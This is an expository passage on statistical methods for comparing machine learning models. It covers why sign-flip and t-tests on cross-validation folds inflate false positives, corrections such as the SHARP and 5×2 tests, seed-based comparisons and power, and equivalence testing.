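A significant sign-flip test supports a conclusion about these two trained models, on cases like those in the test set and under the same test conditions. Changing the conditions can reverse the result. Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, trailed Meta's Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points on science questions when the prompt had no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it had two. Both gaps were significant. With the two settings averaged, Qwen2-1.5B would have appeared to be the better model, and the reversal would have been hidden.

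The test also can't show that the procedure that produced model A is better than the one that produced model B. If a researcher trains the same network twice on the same data, changing only the seed, one trained model may turn out a point more accurate than the other by luck. If the two disagree on 10% of 10,000 test cases, a typical result is that the first is right on 550 of those cases and the second on 450, which gives p = 0.002. The test is correct, because the first model is better and anyone choosing between the two should use it. But the training procedures were identical, and another pair of seeds could just as easily favour the second run.

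Adding test cases measures the same two models more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the result changes from one training run to the next. Researchers who want to compare training procedures therefore have to train more models. They can then flip the signs of the differences between the procedures, using one difference for each fold or seed.

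## Comparing two training procedures with cross-validation

A training procedure turns data and a seed into a trained model. Researchers who invent one usually want to know whether it would also outperform another procedure after training on a new sample from the same population. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) separates this question from the comparison of two trained models, and notes that it would ideally be answered with many independent training sets. Most researchers have too little data for that, so they use cross-validation. They run both procedures on the same folds and subtract the scores, which gives one difference per fold.

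The average of these differences is a sensible estimate. Cross-validation estimates a procedure's average performance over possible training sets better than it estimates the performance of any particular trained model. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) examines one setting in which the correlation between the cross-validated error and the true error of the model trained on the whole data set was below 1%. It is harder to estimate how much the average difference would vary from sample to sample. Flipping the signs of the fold differences to do this gives too many false positives because the folds are not independent.

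### Why the sign-flip test fails on folds

With 100 cases and ten folds, each model trains on 90 cases, and any two training sets share 80 of them. Each case is tested once and helps train the models for the other nine folds. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive the variance of a cross-validated score from these two roles, as test case and training case. A few unusual cases that happen to suit procedure A can raise its score in the folds where they are tested and improve the models it trains for the other folds. Chance variation in the sample therefore tends to shift all the fold differences in the same direction, which makes them positively correlated.

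The sign-flip test assumes that swapping the two procedures' scores in any selection of folds leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If D₁ and D₂, the score differences in folds 1 and 2, are positively correlated, swapping the scores in fold 1 alone makes the correlation negative and so changes the distribution. When the procedures are equal, only a swap in every fold at once is guaranteed to preserve the distribution, because it merely exchanges the names A and B. That leaves two arrangements, and a two-sided test based on them always gives p = 1. Flipping each fold separately is still a permutation test, but the proof of its false positive rate no longer applies.

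As an extreme example, suppose a quirk of the sample gives A an advantage of exactly two percentage points in all ten folds. Only two of the 1,024 sign patterns produce an average that far from zero, so p = 0.002. But all ten differences come from the same quirk, and another sample could just as easily favour B.

### The size of the error

Let D₁, …, D_K be the fold differences, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average D̄ combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

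Var(D̄) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²]/K² = σ²(1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K).

A paired t-test estimates this variance as S²/K, where S² is the sample variance of the fold differences. To see what S² misses, write each difference as

D_j = μ + C + e_j.

Here μ is the true difference between the procedures, C is luck that all the folds share, with variance ρσ², and e_j is luck specific to fold j, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Shared luck moves every difference up or down by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread around the average. S² therefore averages σ²(1 − ρ), and the t-test's estimate of the variance averages

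σ²(1 − ρ)/K.

The true variance is larger than this by a factor of

(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9/0.9 = 2.11, so the true standard error is √2.11 = 1.45 times the estimated one. A t-test on ten differences rejects at the 5% level when their average is more than 2.26 estimated standard errors from zero. If the differences are normally distributed, this is as likely as a correct t-statistic exceeding 2.26/1.45 = 1.56 in either direction, which has a probability of about 15%.

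The sign-flip test has nearly the same problem. When the procedures are equally good, the averages produced by flipping signs have an expected variance of σ²/K, but the variance of the actual average is 1.9 times as large. For ten roughly normal differences, the test rejects about as often as the t-test.

Many researchers repeat the whole cross-validation with new random folds to make the result more stable. Thirty repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 300 differences. The table gives the formula's results for a nominal 5% t-test, assuming every pair of differences has the same correlation.

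| Correlation ρ | True/estimated standard error, 10 differences | False positive rate | True/estimated standard error, 300 differences | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.24 | 10% | 4.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 15% | 5.86 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 26% | 8.72 | 82% |

The t-test counts each new difference as new evidence, but the sample is still the same size. O'Connell and Speiser proved that the main part of the variance in K-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on K. Repeating cross-validation reduces the noise from dividing the data at random, but not the variance from drawing this particular sample.

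If researchers knew ρ, they could simply correct the standard error. One run of cross-validation can't tell them, because it supplies a mean and a sample variance, and there are three unknowns: μ, σ² and ρ. Suppose the sample variance of ten fold differences, measured in percentage points, is 9. All these combinations would produce that value on average:

| σ² | ρ | σ²(1 − ρ) | True standard error of the average |
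|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.38 points |
| 18 | 0.5 | 9 | 3.15 points |

An average difference of 2.5 points would be strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the last. The scores of individual test cases don't solve the problem. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Every test for a single run therefore needs some assumption about the correlation.

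### How common the error is

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often researchers ignore this dependence. Zeng and colleagues searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 and found 1,875 studies published between June 2020 and June 2025 that compared the performance of models. Of these, 1,008 did not clearly report a statistical test or a confidence interval. Most of the rest either did not use fold scores in their tests or described their methods too vaguely. Excluding all of these, along with studies that gave only confidence intervals and one whose permutation test shuffled the wrong variables, left 210.

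Of these 210 studies, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds, most often a paired t-test or the rank-based Wilcoxon test. Of the other six, four used the corrected resampled t-test and one used the 5×2 test, both described below, and one used a test based on how often each model did better across the folds.

The proportion did not change detectably over the five years. It was also unrelated to the journal's impact factor, its policies on statistics and openness, or whether a study shared its data and code. With only six exceptions, these comparisons could have missed fairly large differences. Still, a reader can't assume a prestigious journal has checked for this problem. Zeng and colleagues say they made the same mistake in their own earlier work.

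### Two equally good procedures

To measure false positive rates, Zeng and colleagues needed pairs of procedures that they knew were equally good. They drew a sample from a large data set and made two copies of the sample. They shuffled the labels of the same proportion of cases in each copy, but chose the cases separately. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, using the same folds, and scored all the models against the original labels.

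This is like training on labels from two equally careless annotators. One annotator's mistakes may hurt the classifier more in a particular sample, but a new sample would bring new mistakes, and neither annotator is better on average. Any significant difference is therefore a false positive for someone comparing the two procedures.

The data were images of handwritten digits, brain scans for predicting age, maps of forest cover and networks of biochemical reactions. Zeng and colleagues used three or four sample sizes between 100 and 2,000 cases for each data set, which made 14 combinations of data set and sample size. They tested each combination with ten levels of label noise and three ways to choose the algorithm's settings, for a total of 14 × 10 × 3 = 420 scenarios. They repeated each scenario on up to 100 samples that had no cases in common.

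With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test had average false positive rates of about 19% at the nominal 5% level. With 30 repetitions the rate was 77%, and it kept rising towards 100% as the number of repetitions increased. The rate was significantly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios with a single run and in all of them with 30 repetitions.

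The formula gives both of these rates, 19% for ten differences and 77% for 300, if every pair of differences has a correlation of about 0.13. The real correlations must have varied between scenarios, so 0.13 is only a rough summary, but a modest correlation is enough to produce this many false positives.

Zeng and colleagues also included a paired permutation test, which flips the sign of each fold difference independently. Its false positive rate was inflated too, as they expected, because the test assumes that the differences are independent. Replacing a t-test with a permutation test removes the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, but that assumption was not the main problem.

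Testing individual cases instead of folds raises the false positive rate further. On the biochemical data, with one run of cross-validation, the rate was 24% for a t-test on fold averages and 38% for a t-test on the errors for individual cases. The second rate is probably higher because all the cases in a fold share the same two trained models. The case-by-case sign-flip test in the previous section avoids this problem by using fixed models and a separate test set.

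A finding can be true even if the test used to support it was invalid. Dependence between folds distorts the standard error, but the average difference is still a valid estimate, and a large difference can remain significant after a proper correction. Suppose ten fold differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. If they average 2.5 points, the ordinary t-test gives p = 0.027, and multiplying the standard error by 1.45 raises this to 0.10. If they average 5 points, p stays below 0.01 even after the correction. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing earlier findings rather than dismissing them, and they don't claim that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions. A comparison of models may also be only a small part of a study.

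### How the number of folds changes the p-value

Researchers can freely choose the number of folds and repetitions, and readers rarely question the choice. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) studied how much this choice affects p-values. They used brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, people with autism from people without it, and girls from boys.

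They created two models with what they called the same intrinsic predictive power. They drew a random vector with one number for each feature and trained a logistic regression in each fold. They then added the vector to the regression's weights to get one model and subtracted it to get the other. Finally, they compared the two models' scores across all folds and repetitions, and repeated the whole experiment 100 times for each combination of settings.

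With an ordinary paired t-test, p-values fell as the number of folds rose from 2 to 50 and as the number of repetitions rose from 1 to 10. For the scans of girls and boys, going from one repetition to ten increased the proportion of significant results by an average of 49 percentage points, and going from 2 folds to 50 increased it by 7 points. The pattern was similar for small neural networks. It also largely held when Jafrasteh and colleagues used two unrelated random vectors instead of opposite ones, and permutation tests instead of t-tests.

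The two models usually differ in accuracy, so the proportion of significant results is not a false positive rate. Suppose there are two features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The first averages 1 in patients and −1 in controls, and the second is pure noise. With plenty of data, logistic regression gives them weights close to 2 and 0. If the random vector is (1, 0.5), adding it gives the first model weights of 3 and 0.5, and subtracting it gives the second model weights of 1 and −0.5. The first model classifies 83.8% of new cases correctly and the second 81.4%.

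Reversing the vector would exchange the two models, so neither has an advantage on average over all possible vectors. But Jafrasteh and colleagues drew one vector for each experiment and used it in every fold. For that vector, one model really is better, and a valid test should detect this with enough data. The mistakes in Zeng and colleagues' simulations belong to the sampled cases, so a new sample replaces them, but it would not replace a random vector that belongs to the procedures.

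The experiment therefore can't show how many of the significant results were false. The effect of repetition is still worrying, because repeating cross-validation on the same people adds little information about the population. That can't justify such a large rise in the number of significant results, whether or not the models differ. The effect of using more folds is harder to interpret, because more folds also give each model more training data.

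Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five real types of classifier, including random forests and neural networks, without using the random vectors. They compared each pair in 100 ways, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions. For the scans of girls and boys, none of the ten pairs differed significantly in all 100 comparisons. In the Alzheimer's data, average accuracies ranged from 78% to 80%, yet some combinations produced significant differences. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports the best one can therefore find a significant difference between very similar classifiers.

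For a single data set, Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest using McNemar's test or DeLong's test, which compares AUCs, consistently across studies. In their experiments, these tests' results depended less on the number of folds. This makes the tests harder to manipulate, but they can still be invalid. When Zeng and colleagues applied DeLong's test to pooled predictions from ten-fold cross-validation, its false positive rate was 21% for one run and 77% for 30 runs.

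### Correcting the t-test

In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed the corrected resampled t-test, which replaces the unknown correlation with a guess. Let J be the number of differences, n₁ the number of training cases in each split and n₂ the number of test cases. The statistic is

T = D̄/√((1/J + n₂/n₁)S²).

The guess is that ρ equals the proportion of cases in the test set, n₂/(n₁ + n₂). With ten folds this is 0.1, so the correction multiplies the standard error by 1.45 for a single run, as in the example above, and by 5.9 for 300 differences. Repetition can make the ordinary test's standard error as small as we like, but not the corrected test's, because the term n₂/n₁ remains however large J becomes.

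The guess comes from a simplifying assumption that the error on a test case depends on the case but not on which training set produced the model. Under this assumption, scores from two random splits are correlated only because their test sets overlap. Within a single run of K-fold cross-validation, the test folds don't overlap, and the correlation comes from the effect of the training data, which the assumption ignores. The correction may still work well there, but this assumption doesn't justify it.

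In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, with repeated cross-validation, the corrected test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with ten folds and 19% of those with five. A typical correlation of 0.13 instead of 0.1 would produce roughly this result, since the formula then gives a false positive rate of about 9% for ten folds. In a second set of simulations, built differently, the corrected test controlled the false positive rate.

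The guess can also be too high. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, studied random splits that put 20% of the cases in the test set. If the correlation were 0.2, averaging over 20 splits would be as precise as using a test set about four times larger. On real data, they found gains equivalent to a test set up to about 11 times larger, which implies a correlation nearer to 0.04. They studied the scores of one algorithm at a time and removed the variation in the trained models' true accuracy, so these figures do not carry over directly to differences between procedures. The results still show that a researcher can repeat cross-validation to get a more precise estimate, as long as the test doesn't count every repetition as new data.

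### Splitting the data in half

The 5×2 test, which Thomas Dietterich proposed in 1998, avoids overlapping training sets within each run. The researcher splits the data in half five times and, each time, trains on each half and tests on the other. The statistic is

T = D₁/√((S₁² + S₂² + S₃² + S₄² + S₅²)/5),

where D₁ is the first difference from the first split and each S² is the variance of the two differences from one split. The test kept its false positive rate under control in Zeng and colleagues' simulations. However, the numerator uses only one of the ten differences, so the test often misses real effects. Nadeau and Bengio found that even when they discarded 40% of the data for rival tests, those tests had more power.

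Nadeau and Bengio also suggested a way to estimate the variance without guessing the correlation. The researcher splits the data into two halves and runs the complete comparison separately in each. Because the halves share no cases, the two results are independent, and half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one such result. Repeating this with about ten random splits makes the estimate more stable. The researcher then uses it as the variance of the comparison on the full data. Results from half the data normally vary more, so the estimate is usually too large and the test is conservative.

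Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test, short for "Split-HAlf RePeated", uses the halves for the estimated difference as well as its variance:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation within each half for both procedures, and average the fold differences. This gives one result for A and one for B.
3. Repeat with new random halves, for a total of J divisions.
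4. Average all 2J results and divide by a standard error that allows for their correlation.

The two results from the same division are independent because A and B share no cases. Results from different divisions share cases and have some correlation ρ. If σ² is now the variance of a single half's result, the variance of the overall average is

Var(D̄) = σ²(1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J).

This design allows both σ² and ρ to be estimated. Half the squared difference between A and B in the same division averages σ². Half the squared difference between results from different divisions averages σ²(1 − ρ), so the two averages together give ρ. Zeng and colleagues fit both values jointly by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed results and no true difference, but their fit relies on the same comparison.

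In simulations, SHARP's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in almost none of the 420 scenarios. To measure power, some of the labels were shuffled in one of two copies of the data. With five folds, SHARP detected the difference more often than any other valid test in the comparison, and its power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test. Its power was slightly higher than the corrected t-test's in one set of simulations and similar in the other. SHARP's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time.

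SHARP's main drawback is its smaller training sets. With 1,000 cases and five folds, ordinary cross-validation trains each model on 800 cases, but SHARP trains each on only 400, so it compares the procedures as they perform with 400 training cases. A neural network might perform worse than logistic regression with 400 cases but better with 800. Two procedures that are equally good with 800 cases might also differ with 400, and SHARP could then correctly detect a difference that is irrelevant to the researcher's question.

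Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their simulations probably understate its effect. Bad labels usually harm a model whether it has 400 training cases or 800, so the same procedure is better at both sizes. The simulations don't include a new method whose advantage appears only with more data. The researchers recommend SHARP as the default for a single data set and the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative, especially when data are scarce.

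SHARP also takes a lot of computation. With 60 divisions and five folds in each half, the researcher has to train 60 × 2 × 5 = 600 models for each procedure. That is easy for logistic regression but may be impossible for a large network.

### Large samples and several data sets

More data does not always remove the difficulty. Some confidence intervals for cross-validation rely on the scores behaving almost as if they were independent when the sample is large. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, showed that such intervals can work for each of two procedures but fail for the difference between them. Their main example compares two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets some weights to zero.

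For one version, replacing a single training case has little effect compared with the variation in error between test cases. Subtracting the two versions' errors cancelled most of that variation, so the small effects of changing the training data became relatively important. The theory requires the ratio of the training effect to the test-case variation, multiplied by the sample size n, to shrink towards zero. This product does shrink for one version, but for the difference it grows at least as fast as √n. The intervals then contain the true difference much less often than they should, even though they are meant to estimate only the average accuracy of the models trained in that run, which is easier to estimate than the accuracy of the procedures.

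Researchers with several independent data sets can more simply run cross-validation within each one to get a single average difference from each. These averages don't share any cases, so flipping their signs separately is valid if the two procedures' scores are exchangeable within each data set. Zeng and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when there are more than five data sets. The test flips the signs of ranks, so five data sets are too few for a two-sided result at the 5% level, just as five disagreements between two models are. Zeng and colleagues also warn that power is low with fewer than ten data sets, and many biomedical researchers struggle to find even two or three comparable ones.

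## Random seeds as the unit of comparison

Researchers who train large networks rarely use cross-validation. They usually have one training set and one test set and repeat only the training, each time with a new seed. The seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the training data and any other random choices in the program. Small differences early in training can grow, so two runs that differ only in their seed often produce networks that make different mistakes.

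Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The researchers had already compared several training sets and recipes using single runs. All the differences they had tried to explain were smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds, so they withdrew five conclusions.

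A claim that one training procedure beats another is about the average over seeds, so each run supplies one observation, however many test questions there are. Runs of the same procedure can differ widely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned by coin toss, to see whether a model could improve without being told which answers were right. Eight runs from one starting model began at 13.5% accuracy on 200 arithmetic problems. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points across all eight.

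Mao and colleagues therefore treated the seed as the unit of comparison. They paired runs by seed number and flipped the sign of each pair's difference. When they used the same seeds at several starting points, they first averaged over the starting points so that each seed counted once. They also gave intervals for the success rate. If none of eight runs succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 37%.

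### Seeds, training data and test data

The difference between two procedures can vary for at least three reasons: the seeds, the sample of training data and the sample of test data. If a researcher trains each procedure with k seeds on one training set and scores every run on one test set, the variance of the average difference is roughly

Var(D̄) = σ²_train + σ²_test + σ²_seed/k.

Adding seeds shrinks only the last term. If each source has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error is 1.48 points with five seeds and 1.42 with 100. A test that uses only the variation between seeds would estimate it as 0.45 points with five seeds and 0.10 with 100.

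That test is still valid for the narrower claim that A beats B on average when trained on this data set and scored on this test set. Once the training and test data are fixed, runs with different seeds are independent, unlike cross-validation folds. Extending the claim to new data requires more training samples, a larger test set, or both.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured some of these sources separately. The study trained small agents to find a red ball on a grid while seeing only the squares in front of them. It compared an LSTM, which has a memory, with an MLP, which does not. Each network was trained with the same 30 seeds and tested on 64 maps. The LSTM succeeded 84.0% of the time and the MLP 58.9%. The LSTM did better on 29 of the seeds and tied on the other.

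Some maps were much harder than others, so the choice of 64 maps adds an uncertainty of about ±7 points to any estimate of the MLP's success on new maps, however many seeds the researcher uses. The gap between the networks is less sensitive to the choice of maps, because many of the same maps are hard for both. Estimating the gap to within ±5 points still takes 21 seeds for these 64 maps and 178 for new maps in general, and adding maps would take much less computation than adding seeds.

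The agents also chose their actions partly at random, so replaying the same trained agent could change its score. Playing each agent three times instead of once only reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point gap from 43 to 36. The extra plays helped much more with a cruder measure, whether a run had "acquired" the task by passing a threshold. Replaying the agents changed this result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a ten-point difference in the proportion of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one play per agent and 46 with three.

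### The smallest possible p-value

With k paired seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of a sign-flip test is 2/2ᵏ, the same as with k disagreements between two trained models.

If the runs are not paired, the researcher can shuffle them between the two groups. The null hypothesis is then that both procedures have the same distribution of scores. With k runs of each procedure, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose k runs out of 2k. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, as in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment with eight cups, so the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

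| Runs of each procedure | Sign patterns | Smallest p, paired | Ways to form the groups | Smallest p, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

With five paired seeds, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if one classifier beats the other by 20 points on every seed. A t-test has no such limit, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and three or four runs are too few to check that.

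*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a cautious rule for claiming small improvements. Researchers train both versions with the same seeds and claim an improvement only if the sign-flip test gives p < 0.05 and a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero. Du tried the rule with three seeds on image and news classification. Identical versions gave an average difference of zero and p = 1. Changes intended to help, such as label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, gave average gains of 0.64 to 1.82 points, but none satisfied the rule.

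These results provide little evidence about how well the rule works. Two identical programs with identical seeds should give identical scores, so the no-effect condition could not produce a false positive. Measuring the false positive rate would require independent runs of the same recipe. In the other conditions the rule had no power, because three seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Du reports some values of 0.24 because the test sampled the eight sign patterns at random instead of listing them. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.03 and p = 0.003 for the two changes to the news classifier. Du considers such results too optimistic, but those changes may have helped.

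The bootstrap interval has the opposite problem. It comes from resampling the three differences with replacement, so if all three are positive, every resampled average is positive and the interval excludes zero. Two equally good procedures will give three differences of the same sign one time in four. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) uses similar intervals with four seeds, but only to describe whether the runs agree. The combined rule needs at least six seeds, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625, although Du expects it to have reasonable power for moderate effects with five or more.

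Restricting which runs can be shuffled raises the minimum possible p-value further. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared six runs trained only on reasoning examples with nine runs that had a second phase of training on ordinary conversations. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 runs into groups of six and nine, and the permutation test gave p = 0.0008. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. Shuffling only among runs with the same version left 16 arrangements, so p could not be below 0.0625, and the result was 0.125. The second phase may well matter, but its effect can't be separated from that of the data using these runs.

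### Pairing runs by seed number

Pairing makes a comparison more precise only if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. For scores A and B from the same seed,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

so the covariance has to be positive.

When two procedures train the same architecture, a shared seed can give them the same starting weights and the same order of data. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) arranged this by setting the seed before building the network and loading the data. Two different architectures cannot have the same starting weights, because they have different numbers of weights. The data order may also differ, since the larger network uses more random numbers before the program shuffles the data. A separate random number generator for the data order prevents this. Without one, two runs with the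 same seed may share neither starting weights nor data order, which leaves no reason to pair them.

Reveron-Fonseca's results show that pairing runs by seed can gain little. The standard deviation of success rates across seeds was 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. If the two networks' scores were unrelated, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0 points. The study's seed counts imply a standard deviation of about 11.7 points for this difference.

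Giving two runs the same starting weights does not guarantee that their scores will be positively correlated. Knopov and Shvai (2026) examined public collections of trained networks in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. In one collection, with ten matched seeds, the correlation was −0.23 between scores for two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights) and −0.44 for two activation functions (which determine how each unit responds to its input). With only ten pairs, neither value is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign that pairing helped. The correlation was 0.48 for two learning rates used to train film-review classifiers, but both runs in each of those pairs started from the same pretrained language model, so they shared much more than a seed number.

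A useless pairing does not raise the false positive rate of the sign-flip test, but it can leave a small experiment with too little power. With five runs of each procedure, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with pairing and 0.008 without it. The researcher should decide whether to pair the runs before seeing the results. If there is no good reason to expect a positive correlation between paired runs, it is better to use different seeds for the two procedures and shuffle the procedure labels across all the runs. Using the same seeds and then ignoring the pairing is riskier, because a negative correlation would make the observed difference vary more than the shuffled differences.

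### Power with few seeds

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) compares a training method called Simple-PAT with four alternatives on four computer vision tasks. Simple-PAT searches for images on which the network does badly and trains on them. Nugent and Deng trained five networks with each method, searched for each network's largest error, and compared the methods using the Mann–Whitney test. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, all five Simple-PAT networks did better than all five networks trained with the alternative, giving p = 0.0079, the smallest value possible with five networks per method.

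The other three comparisons came from a task in which the network estimates the angle of a surface. Four Simple-PAT networks had worst errors between 19° and 28°, but the fifth's was 44°. If four of a method's five runs beat every run of the rival method but the fifth does worse than all of them, the p-value rises from 2/252 to 38/252, or 0.15. Two of the three comparisons had this p-value, and the third had p = 0.056.

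Nugent and Deng estimated the power of this test by rescaling the five observed scores for each method so that the rival's typical error was 1.5 times Simple-PAT's, then resampling them. Average power across the four rivals was 0.33 with five seeds per method, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with 15.

The failed run explains these numbers almost completely. In the resampled data, each Simple-PAT run has a one-in-five chance of being the failure. With five runs, the test is significant only if there are no failures, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33. With ten runs it can be significant with up to two failures, and with 15 runs, up to four. The binomial probabilities of staying within these limits are 0.68 and 0.84, nearly the same as the simulated power.

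The estimates therefore depend heavily on a failure rate based on one failure in five runs. When Nugent and Deng repeated the experiment with 15 seeds, two runs had errors above 40°. At a failure rate of 2 in 15, the same calculation gives a power of 0.49, 0.86 and 0.96. With 15 seeds, all four comparisons were significant, with p-values of at most 0.002. The average worst error was still 27°, so the original result was non-significant because there were too few runs.

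When differences are roughly normal, a formula can replace the simulation. Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ the true average difference. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of paired seeds is about

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/Δ².

With this formula, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a 20-point gap between the LSTM and the MLP takes 3 seeds, a 10-point gap takes 11, and a 5-point gap takes 43. The first figure is too low because the formula assumes that the researcher knows s. A t-test with three seeds has to estimate s, which reduces the power to about 0.4, and a sign-flip test with three seeds has no power.

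*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating s from a pilot study of about ten seeds. A smaller pilot can give a very inaccurate estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs and calculated that they would need 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, with 90% power. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

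With enough seeds, even a small difference becomes statistically significant. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca compared the LSTM with a memory-free network of the same size that also received the number of steps taken so far. The LSTM was 3.3 points better on average over 20 seeds, and an exact sign-flip test gave p = 0.021, or 0.041 after correction for multiple comparisons. But the plan had required a gap of at least 15 points to support the claim that memory mattered, and the 95% interval was 0.9 to 6.0. Most of the LSTM's original advantage had come from knowing how many steps had been taken.

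### Testing for equivalence

Papers often report that a new method performs "on par" with an old one because the difference was not significant. With two or three seeds, a non-significant result means very little, since the test would probably have missed a real difference. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which uses three seeds throughout, notes that it can rule out only large effects.

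An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference Δ is at least this large in one direction or the other:

|Δ| ≥ δ.

The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to reject Δ ≤ −δ and the other to reject Δ ≥ δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

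Knopov and Shvai applied this test to an earlier comparison of two ways to train a type of image model, with only two runs per method. The average AUCs were 0.702 and 0.708, a difference within the margin of 0.01. However, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, and p was 0.33, so the test did not show equivalence. In simulations with the same variation between runs, the test with two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical.

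For methods that are truly equal, the number of runs of each that gives 80% power is about

n = 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²,

where s is now the standard deviation between runs of one method. Here s was 0.008, which gives 11 runs, or 12 with a correction for small samples. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the number to 45. If the true difference were equal to the observed one, about 42 runs would be necessary even with the original margin.

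Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on 1,000 runs of one small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a long tail of bad runs. They repeatedly drew two separate groups from these runs, so there was no true difference between the groups. With a margin of 1.73 points and 12 runs per group, the test declared equivalence in 79% of draws, close to the predicted 83%. When they shifted one group's accuracy by exactly the margin, the test wrongly declared equivalence in no more than 5.5% of draws in any setting.

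Knopov and Shvai also analysed published predictions from 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. The developers of these copies had fine-tuned them with several learning rates, and Knopov and Shvai compared two of the rates on three language tasks. All figures below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | Standard deviation between runs | Difference between learning rates | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point | Equivalent within 2 points |
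|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Not shown | Yes |
| RTE | 6.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 to 12.3 | Not shown | Not shown |

On MNLI, the learning rates are significantly different and also equivalent within one point, which is possible because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. On RTE, showing equivalence within one point would take more than 600 runs of each method, even if the two methods were identical.

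A small pilot study tends to make the main experiment too small here too. When Knopov and Shvai estimated s from five runs per group of the CIFAR-10 network and applied the formula, the main experiment demonstrated equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Many pilots underestimated s, and most contained none of the worst runs. Using the upper limit of an 80% confidence interval for the variance raised the rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. Rare failures can also make the equivalence test invalid. If 2 runs in 15 fail badly, five runs will contain no failure about half the time, and a method that sometimes fails can then look equivalent to one that never does.

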